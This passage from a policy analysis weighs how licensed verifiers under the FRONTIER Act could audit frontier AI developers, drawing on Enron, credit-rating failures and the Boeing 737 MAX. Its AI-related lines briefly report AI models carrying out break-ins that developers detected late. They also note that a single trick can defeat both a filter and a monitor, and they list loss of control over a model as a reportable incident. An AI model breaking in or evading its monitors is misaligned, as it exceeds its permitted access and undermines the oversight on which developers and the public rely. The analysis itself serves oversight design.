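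Congress could instead make verifiers liable for gross negligence up to a cap and require them to insure against it. A $100 million cap would add only $5 million to the expected cost of silence. The main benefit would be that an insurer, with its own money at stake, would want to examine the verifier's methods before covering it. This would give the Under Secretary a second organisation watching the verifiers.

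### The penalty for a knowing lie

Section 5 forbids a verifier to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion, but sets no fine for violations. A developer, by contrast, can be fined up to $1 million a day for misrepresenting a material fact in its response to an assessment. In its summary of section 5, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the ban and the developers' fines but doesn't mention that verifiers face no fine.

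If a verifier lied, the Under Secretary would still have to revoke its licence for breaking section 5. A person who lied to the government could also go to prison for up to five years under general federal criminal law, if a prosecutor proved that the person knew the statement was false. California's AB 1405 also relies on other authorities for punishment. According to Mondaq, a confirmed violation is grounds for removing an auditor from the registry and referring it to the state Attorney General.

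The Under Secretary couldn't add a federal fine by regulation, because an agency needs a statute that authorises one. Congress could apply the developers' rate of $1 million a day to verifiers. A false statement that stood for 700 days would then cost the verifier $700 million, the amount needed to make honesty profitable in the example. Most verifiers would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the law should also penalise the person who signed the report and make the verifier repay its fees.

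### Whether competition rewards quality

Supporters of the bill expect competition to make verifiers better. King argues that building a track record would give each verifier an incentive to excel, on top of the threat to its licence. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, argues that competition forces the science of measuring AI safety to keep pace with AI itself, and that the verifiers best at identifying risks and finding effective, affordable remedies would earn the right to keep working. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, instead expects verifiers to enforce the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost, because "anything else is bad business".

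The model can also include the value of a good reputation. If being known for accuracy wins a verifier more than $50 million of new business, honesty pays even when nobody would ever expose its silence. King and Scholl therefore disagree about whether developers would seek out an accurate verifier. King's own examples support Scholl. King writes that no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or more expensive than its rivals. Speed and low prices are useful if the quality stays the same, but neither makes a developer more willing to accept a harsh report.

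A developer would want a strict verifier if someone else rewarded it for having one. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, and to make frontier AI risks insurable. If a developer paid $200 million a year in premiums and a respected verifier's approval cut them by 15%, the developer would save $30 million a year, more than the verifier's whole fee. However, an insurer covers only a small part of a catastrophic loss, so it has limited reason to offer such a discount. Scholl adds that some of the developer's customers may prefer a lenient verifier, because they want new features and don't bear the full risk either. He bases his prediction largely on credit-rating agencies.

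Scholl is therefore probably right about the bill as written, because developers would choose the verifiers and the chance of exposure is low. His argument that random assignment would destroy the competition meant to improve methods is less convincing, because assignment doesn't have to be random. The Under Secretary could give the next client to the verifier with the best score on the planted flaws. If better testing raised a verifier's chance of winning a $100 million client from one in three to one in two, spending almost $17 million on that testing would be worthwhile.

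This would also be closer than the bill to what Freedman describes, since officials would measure quality and the best verifiers would keep working as a result. But it requires an office that can tell good work from bad. Freedman concedes that competition can be abused and that accreditation can become a rubber stamp, but he considers these familiar problems that people know how to work on.

Another argument for a market applies no matter who chooses the verifier. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield writes that many of the necessary tests don't exist yet and that licensing would draw investment and talent into developing them. A levy that paid enough would also attract investment and talent. The market would be small, though. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five very large developers, so all the verifiers together would share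 about $100 million a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market to take years to set up. At first, there may be only one or two verifiers and little competition of either kind.

### What a developer gains from a voluntary audit

Where audits are optional, developers need a reason to have one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents a trusted signal and "legal clarity" as benefits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) says the state proposals Fathom was promoting would give companies some legal immunity if they prove they follow safety standards. California enacted a weaker benefit, which lets a court treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive.

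Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of being sued over harm from a model, and would lose half the time and pay $500 million. An audit that reduced its chance of losing to 40% would save it $5 million a year on average, while full immunity would save it $25 million. The developer would pay $2 million for an audit under California's rule, but not $20 million. SB 813 keeps the price down by letting developers reuse work from similar audits, such as those under the international standard ISO 42001, once someone has checked for gaps.

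An audit can also hurt the developer in court. AB 1405 requires the auditor to list deficiencies and how to fix them, and Mondaq advises investors that unresolved deficiencies may affect a company's exposure to lawsuits. If an unfixed deficiency listed in the report raised the developer's chance of losing from 50% to 70%, the audit would cost it $10 million a year on average. The developer benefits from an audit only if it fixes what the auditor finds or hires an auditor that finds little.

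A larger legal benefit would attract more developers but put more pressure on auditors. With full immunity, a favourable report is worth $25 million a year, so a developer has more reason to leave an auditor that refuses to give one. People harmed by the model would also lose their right to compensation because of a report that might be wrong. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call such limits on liability a risky bet while the size of AI's risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them. California's weaker rule lets a court consider the quality of the audit, which gives developers a reason to choose an auditor whose work would survive cross-examination.

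The FRONTIER Act gives developers no protection from lawsuits in return for an assessment, and it preserves state laws that apply to everyone, including negligence law. A developer would have to publish a redacted version of each assessment report. If the developer ignored a recommendation and someone was hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the report to argue that the developer knew of the danger.

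## What financial auditing and credit rating show

Company auditors and credit-rating agencies have worked for decades under the arrangement the FRONTIER Act would create, in which a private firm judges the client that chooses and pays it. Studies of both industries show when such firms become lenient and which reforms help.

### How a company audit works

A listed company writes its own accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them every year. The auditor first decides where a serious error is most likely, such as in sales the company records too early. It then tests samples by comparing sales entries with contracts, asking banks to confirm balances and watching staff count stock. Finally, it gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. If it finds illegal acts that managers won't correct, it may have to alert the regulator.

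Congress considered using government auditors when it wrote the Securities Act of 1933, but it left the work to private firms. The client still pays, largely because the money is hard to collect any other way. Shareholders benefit from an audit, but each would prefer that another paid for it. Charging the company spreads the cost over all of them, but it also lets the managers who wrote the accounts influence who checks them. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, described the auditor's position in the Los Angeles Times (2002): "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that an auditor that goes along with everything could end up in jail.

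### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and profited from them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and, as the Los Angeles Times reported, another $27 million for consulting. In February 2001, Andersen staff met to discuss Fastow's conflicts of interest and whether to keep the client. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided they could manage the risks, according to documents described by Fox News (2015). Enron went bankrupt that December.

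Andersen earned about $9 billion a year worldwide, so even $100 million in fees from Enron would have been about 1% of its revenue, far below the accountants' 15% limit. The partners in Houston, where Enron was the largest client, had far more to lose. Antle cautioned in early 2002 that nobody yet knew whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement. Still, a licensing office should ask how much of the lead assessor's pay, as well as the verifier's revenue, depends on keeping the developer as a client.

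In 2002, a jury convicted the auditor Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm surrendered its US licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts that other firms had by then bought most of its practices and its damaged reputation kept it from recovering. Companies had a reason to leave Andersen even before it lost its licences, because investors might distrust any accounts it signed. A developer would have less reason to leave a discredited verifier, since few of the developer's customers would read the verifier's reports.

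The collapse left four large firms. Scholl argues that governments have since deliberately avoided destroying another, for fear of concentrating the market further. An Under Secretary with only four verifiers would probably be just as reluctant to close one. Scholl also notes that penalties can be small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

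### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made four main changes:

- Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
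- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The consulting ban would be easy to copy. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says the ban seems to have worked for auditors so far, whereas rating agencies still earn large sums from other services. A similar rule for verifiers could stop a consultancy from assessing a developer while selling services built on that developer's models. Partner rotation would be harder for a verifier with only one or two people who can lead an assessment, but such a verifier could exchange lead assessors with another.

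Having independent directors choose the verifier would probably help less at an AI developer than it does in financial auditing. Directors represent the shareholders, who benefit from a strict auditor because they lose money if the accounts are false. But most of the people a catastrophe would hurt own no shares in the developer, so the directors might still choose a lenient verifier to let the company release models sooner.

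The Act also restricts a kind of job move that California's rules don't cover. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The same rule could bar a verifier from assessing a developer whose head of safety was recently the verifier's lead assessor.

### What the inspectors have found

The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. Such a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct.

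The figures below come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market. The August 2026 reports cover only the six largest firms.

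| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

Two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, nearly half of the audits inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence. The share among all audits was probably lower, because inspectors mostly choose riskier ones. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* reports that the Big Four's rate of such failures fell slowly through the 2010s, then rose sharply.

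Deficiency rates are a poor measure of whether inspections work, because they also rise when inspectors become stricter. A better method is to compare auditors who face inspection with auditors who don't. Phillip Lamoreaux did this in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), which was possible because some countries, including China, refused to admit US inspectors. Among auditors of foreign companies listed in the US, those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. These results are a good reason to require regular inspections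 of verifiers, which the FRONTIER Act allows but does not require.

### The doubtful improvement of 2025

EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The firm told Ho and Flook that the drop resulted directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also treats the lower rates as meaningful progress by the firms, but warns that inspections don't measure everything about a firm.

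*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions the Big Four's 8% deficiency rate, which would have been between 14% and 17% if earlier trends had continued. The post puts the probability that chance alone explains EY's latest improvement at 1 in 6,000. That calculation assumes inspectors choose audits at random, which they mostly don't, so a change in how they choose could also have lowered the rate.

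In 2025, the House voted to abolish the PCAOB, which inspects the audit firms, as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, then replaced all but one of its members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The board dated its reports on Deloitte and KPMG 21 May 2026, its report on PwC 12 June and its report on EY 22 July. The post suggests, explicitly as speculation, that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. Outsiders can't check this because firms' challenges to draft findings are confidential.

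The Under Secretary could avoid this uncertainty by publishing how many draft findings against each verifier changed after a challenge, and why. The PCAOB's experience also weakens the case for relying on a levy to protect a regulator. Listed companies and brokers fund the board, but the SEC approves its budget and appoints its members, so the levy didn't protect it. If Congress creates a separate board to pay verifiers, it should set the levy by a statutory formula and give board members fixed terms with protection from dismissal.

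### Why credit rating is the closer match

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The safest borrowers are rated AAA, and grades below BBB− are called "speculative", or junk. Like a verifier, an agency uses its own methods to judge a future risk, whereas an auditor mostly checks a record of the past.

Government recognition also gave the agencies a captive market. The SEC began recognising particular agencies in 1975, and regulators used their ratings to decide which bonds some funds could hold and how much capital banks and insurers needed. Borrowers therefore needed a rating from a recognised agency even if investors doubted its judgement. Very large AI developers would need a licensed verifier for a similar reason.

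Investors used to pay for credit ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

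S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, enough to save an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards would not easily explain that pattern.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation, that issuers may give more private information to an agency they pay. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default relative to those paid by investors, and their more optimistic grades predicted higher profits. Both effects could have occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a verifier would have a legal right to the developer's records whoever paid it. Replacing the developer's fee with a levy would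 therefore lose little information beyond what staff might volunteer to a firm they had chosen.

Payers other than the rated company can also bias a judgement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the positions of paying investors. The bias was smaller when the rated company's own investors were more sophisticated. Publishing enough of each verifier's evidence for outside experts to challenge it might also reduce bias.

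Leniency has also brought agencies more business. When Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their municipal bond scales, their clients received higher ratings without becoming any safer. Both agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share, according to *Do Rating Agencies Benefit*.

### What happened when a third agency grew

The growth of Fitch, a credit rating agency, provides evidence on whether competition among verifiers improves their work. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied corporate bonds from the mid-1990s to 2006. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare them.

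As Fitch's market share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and those grades became worse at predicting default and matched the market's view of each bond less closely. In one estimate, companies with speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Accounting ratios predicted defaults no worse when Fitch's share was high, which suggests that the decline wasn't due to Fitch growing most where defaults were hard to predict.

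Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could protect by being accurate. It may also have let issuers shop for a better rating. The first explanation fits the earlier model, in which a verifier loses half a client's value by being honest. With three equal clients, honesty is more profitable if the chance of dishonesty being exposed is above 17%. If a new competitor takes one of those clients, the chance must exceed 25%, because the licence is worth less.

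This is evidence against the hope of Freedman and others that competition will reward quality, at least while clients choose their verifiers. It also suggests that if the Under Secretary is to assign developers to verifiers, the assignments should begin before verifiers start competing for developers.

### Top grades for mortgage securities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled home loans and sold slices of each pool. The lowest slices took the first losses, and credit rating agencies rated the best-protected ones AAA. Banks then combined risky slices from many pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies rated large parts of those AAA too. The three largest agencies' revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

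In 2006, Moody's gave AAA grades to $869 billion of mortgage securities, and 83% of these securities later lost that grade, according to testimony in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry, blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, a lack of resources and the absence of meaningful public oversight.

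But a downgraded security does not necessarily lose money. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA slices of ordinary mortgage pools had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013, and concluded that the agencies' mistakes on those slices were modest. CDOs did far worse. *Collateral Damage* estimates write-downs of $420 billion on $641 billion of CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, or 65% across all the slices.

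Some of those grades didn't follow the agency's own method. Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA slices met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. The agency had adjusted its model's results, and the CDOs with larger adjustments performed worse. The FRONTIER Act makes departures from a verifier's plan a ground for revocation. To make this enforceable, the regulations should require verifiers to record every departure from their methods, with the reason and the result the original method gave.

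*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that CDO slices with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as would be expected if banks chose the most lenient agency. About three quarters of the CDOs it studied consisted of mortgages from 2005 and 2006. When house prices fell, many of those loans failed together.

A verifier could make a similar mistake by assuming that a developer's safeguards fail independently. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests and a separate monitor also misses 1 in 100. Both would miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but closer to 1 in 100 if the same trick defeats both. Verifiers therefore need to test safeguards together, against attackers who can adapt to all of them.

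### Where the comparison breaks down

Auditors have established standards for how accounts should be prepared and how much evidence an opinion requires. An inspector can therefore cite an auditor for never confirming a large bank balance, even if the balance was correct. Verifiers have no comparable standard for deciding whether a safeguard against biological weapons is adequate, but an inspector can still check whether a verifier had enough evidence for its conclusion. A verifier that declared a filter adequate after testing it only in English would fail that inspection, even if the filter worked in every language. The Under Secretary could set such evidence standards long before experts agree on how much risk is acceptable.

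Financial mistakes also come to light much more often. Companies correct false accounts and borrowers default every year, so researchers can compare an agency's ratings with thousands of outcomes. Even so, Becker and Milbourn describe feedback on ratings as slow and imprecise. AI catastrophes would probably be far too rare for anyone to use them to distinguish good verifiers from bad ones.

Less serious incidents could provide some of the missing feedback. When a developer reports a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could check whether the developer's verifier had already identified the weakness that caused it. If two verifiers had similar clients and 20 such incidents each, one that had identified 15 of the weaknesses would deserve more trust than one that had identified two. The comparison would be less useful for judging how well verifiers identify dangers that aren't preceded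 by smaller incidents.

Investors who lose money can sue an auditor, and this threat supplements the inspections. Rating agencies had more protection because US courts generally treated their ratings as opinions covered by the right to free speech. The government eventually made some of them pay, but S&P's $1.375 billion settlement came in 2015, about a decade after the mortgage boom, when many of the people who had approved the ratings had presumably moved on. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers even broader protection after a catastrophe, so regular inspections and fines would have to provide the deterrence that partly comes from lawsuits in auditing.

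Timing matters more for a verifier than for a financial auditor because deaths from an engineered pandemic are irreversible, while money can compensate investors for much of what they lose from a bad audit. An auditor can give a useful opinion months after the year it covers, because the company can still correct its accounts. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies, so a verifier would need to assess the model before publication.

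## What aviation certification shows

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before any airline can carry passengers in it. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent step, so a developer could release a model before its verifier had assessed it. But the FAA's experience is relevant to verifiers because the agency relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. Aviation also has two respected ways of learning from mistakes, confidential reporting and independent accident investigation, and the bill includes only parts of them.

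### Checking by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has delegated certification work to qualified people outside the agency for more than 50 years, as federal law allows. Under the current programme, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who check the company's designs against FAA rules. At the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA called these employees authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they did this work. The FAA is supposed to review their findings according to risk before it issues a certificate.

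According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because their engineers know the products better than officials do and because the agency has too few staff to check everything. The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and to review new or safety-critical ones itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

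A verifier would be more independent than an authorised representative, because a developer couldn't cut its assessors' salaries or block their promotions. It would also have less authority, since its report wouldn't approve anything, whereas a representative's finding counts towards a certificate. But both are paid by the company they check. The 737 MAX is therefore strong evidence against relying on a developer's own staff, and weaker evidence against using outside verifiers.

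### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

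Boeing had a financial reason to play down the new software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The committee traced what Boeing's staff knew and how much of it reached the FAA.

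| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes four seconds | The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result, though at least four authorised representatives knew of it |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | A representative agreed to the plan; the committee has no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
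| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS; hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who approved the removal didn't know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight, but colleagues discounted them | The representative didn't tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the sensors didn't work on most of the fleet | The FAA learned of it after the first crash, more than 14 months later |

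In November 2016, Boeing surveyed more than 520 members of its certification unit. Of the representatives who responded, 39% had experienced what they considered undue pressure. Although 97% understood how to report such pressure, a figure Boeing's chief executive later emphasised, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Much of this concealment may have been legal. Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to share the documents containing the simulator result, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found no breach of the rules. The committee concluded that an aircraft could comply with the regulations and still be unsafe. A compliance audit of an AI developer could similarly miss a dangerous feature that the developer's framework didn't cover.

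The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also investigated, at the request of the Transportation Secretary and members of Congress. According to AVweb's summary, it found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but weaknesses in that process left the FAA with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models.

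After the crashes, the FAA tested pilots' reactions in simulators while deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had also improperly influenced these tests. A verifier can reduce this risk by choosing and briefing its own test subjects, even when it uses the developer's equipment.

The government was responsible for some of the failures. FAA managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including over a rudder cable on the MAX. In a survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Developers could put similar pressure on the Under Secretary who supervises verifiers, so replacing private verifiers with officials wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure.

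### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated wrongly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

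Regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days of the crash. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA announced that it had found no basis in its data for doing so. The next morning, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths, and told them that a part in the wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon, three days after the crash. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego.

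The FAA's decision in December did more harm than the three-day delay that drew much of the criticism. The FAA had already estimated that the danger was large, yet it treated a repair in progress as a sufficient response. A regulator that sets in advance the level of risk that triggers suspension would find it harder to make that choice, though it could still decide wrongly if its estimate of the risk were too low.

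### The 2020 reforms and later reviews

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made several changes to delegated certification:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.
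- The FAA approves each member of a manufacturer's certification unit, and can fine supervisors who interfere with their work.
- Employees of manufacturers gained legal protection when they report safety problems.

Two months later, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The office doubted that the FAA's system could reliably identify the next serious problem at Boeing, and it made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted.

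In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight over Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that four bolts were missing and that poor FAA oversight had contributed. This was a manufacturing error, so it doesn't show that the new design rules had failed. But in February, an expert group created by the 2020 Act reported that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against members of the certification unit through their pay and their ranking for furloughs. The group credited Boeing with reorganising the unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference.

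In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. It alleged, among other violations, that an employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The pressure had therefore continued, but a law now specifically banned it. Congress could add a similar ban to the FRONTIER Act, with fines for a developer's managers who threaten to replace a verifier because of its findings.

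### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed an agreement to defer prosecution and drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the total was compensation to airlines.

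The panel blew out over Oregon two days before the agreement was due to expire. In May 2024, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December.

The Department of Justice reached a different agreement with Boeing on 29 May 2025, under which it would not prosecute the company. As Fortune (2025) reported, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. It could choose its own compliance consultant and would have no independent monitor. Prosecutors argued that a trial might end with no further punishment for Boeing, and O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November.

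Some of the victims' families challenged both agreements. The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected their petitions on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the second agreement, and that it had no power to review whether dropping the case served the public interest. It refused to consider the challenge to the first agreement because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer objected that the same court had called that challenge premature in 2023. The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The prosecution of Boeing had ended without a trial or conviction, more than seven years after the first crash.

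The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Prosecutors alleged that he later learned how much Boeing had expanded the software and hid this from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

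The acquittal shows how hard it is to prove deception when knowledge is spread across a large company. Prosecutors must prove that a particular person knew the truth and meant to mislead, but the person who talks to the regulator may not know what the engineers know. At an AI developer, the staff who answer a verifier's questions might never have seen a worrying test result from another team.

Prosecution still achieved more than the FAA's ordinary penalties. In 2015, Boeing settled 13 FAA investigations with an initial payment of $12 million, after earning more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. The 2021 criminal penalty was 20 times that payment, and nobody can measure how many other companies it deterred. But it came after 346 people had died, and shareholders bore the cost.

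A verifier law therefore needs a disclosure rule that applies before any harm occurs. The right to see a developer's records helps only if the verifier knows what to look for. Congress could also require the developer to hand over any test result that contradicts its safety claims, and make a named executive certify twice a year that it has done so. A civil fine for leaving out a result wouldn't require proof of intent. The law would have to define which results count, though, or developers might hand over more documents than the verifier could review.

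### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their own violations within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate acts, crimes or accidents, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

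The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976, and many people in aviation credit it with preventing accidents. American airlines' fatality rate fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, but nobody can tell how much of that came from reporting, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too. The reports also can't measure how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary.

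AI developers can also learn from one another's warnings. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. These include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. The bill would also provide a confidential channel open to the public, including developers' employees.

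However, the bill offers engineers who report their own mistakes no immunity and no protection from dismissal. Reports go to the office that oversees developers, whereas aviation uses a separate agency because pilots didn't trust the FAA with their reports. Another of Obernolte's bills, H.R. 9363, would set up voluntary reporting and bar the government from using the information to regulate the companies that supply it. That protection is broader than aviation's, because the FAA's waiver covers individuals and excludes serious cases. Congress should combine the FRONTIER Act's compulsory reports from companies with aviation's limited immunity for individuals.

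### Investigators who cannot punish

The NTSB is separate from the FAA. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it can't fine anyone, ground an aircraft or change a rule. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends improvements. Courts can't admit its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies involved in an accident lend engineers to the investigation, which gives the board expertise but also gives the companies a chance to influence the investigation.

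The National Transportation Safety Board is independent, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, it found that Boeing had overlooked the worst effects of such a fire in its safety assessment and that the FAA had missed the omission. But the board relies on others to act on its findings, and in 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX after another incomplete assessment.

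The FRONTIER Act creates no such body and doesn't let the Under Secretary subpoena a developer's documents after an incident. The nearest substitute is to order a new assessment by a verifier, which has a right of access. That would work poorly if the original verifier had missed the problem and its competitors were investigating, or if the Under Secretary's own supervision were at fault.

| Part of the aviation system | In the FRONTIER Act? |
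|---|---|
| Government approval before use | No |
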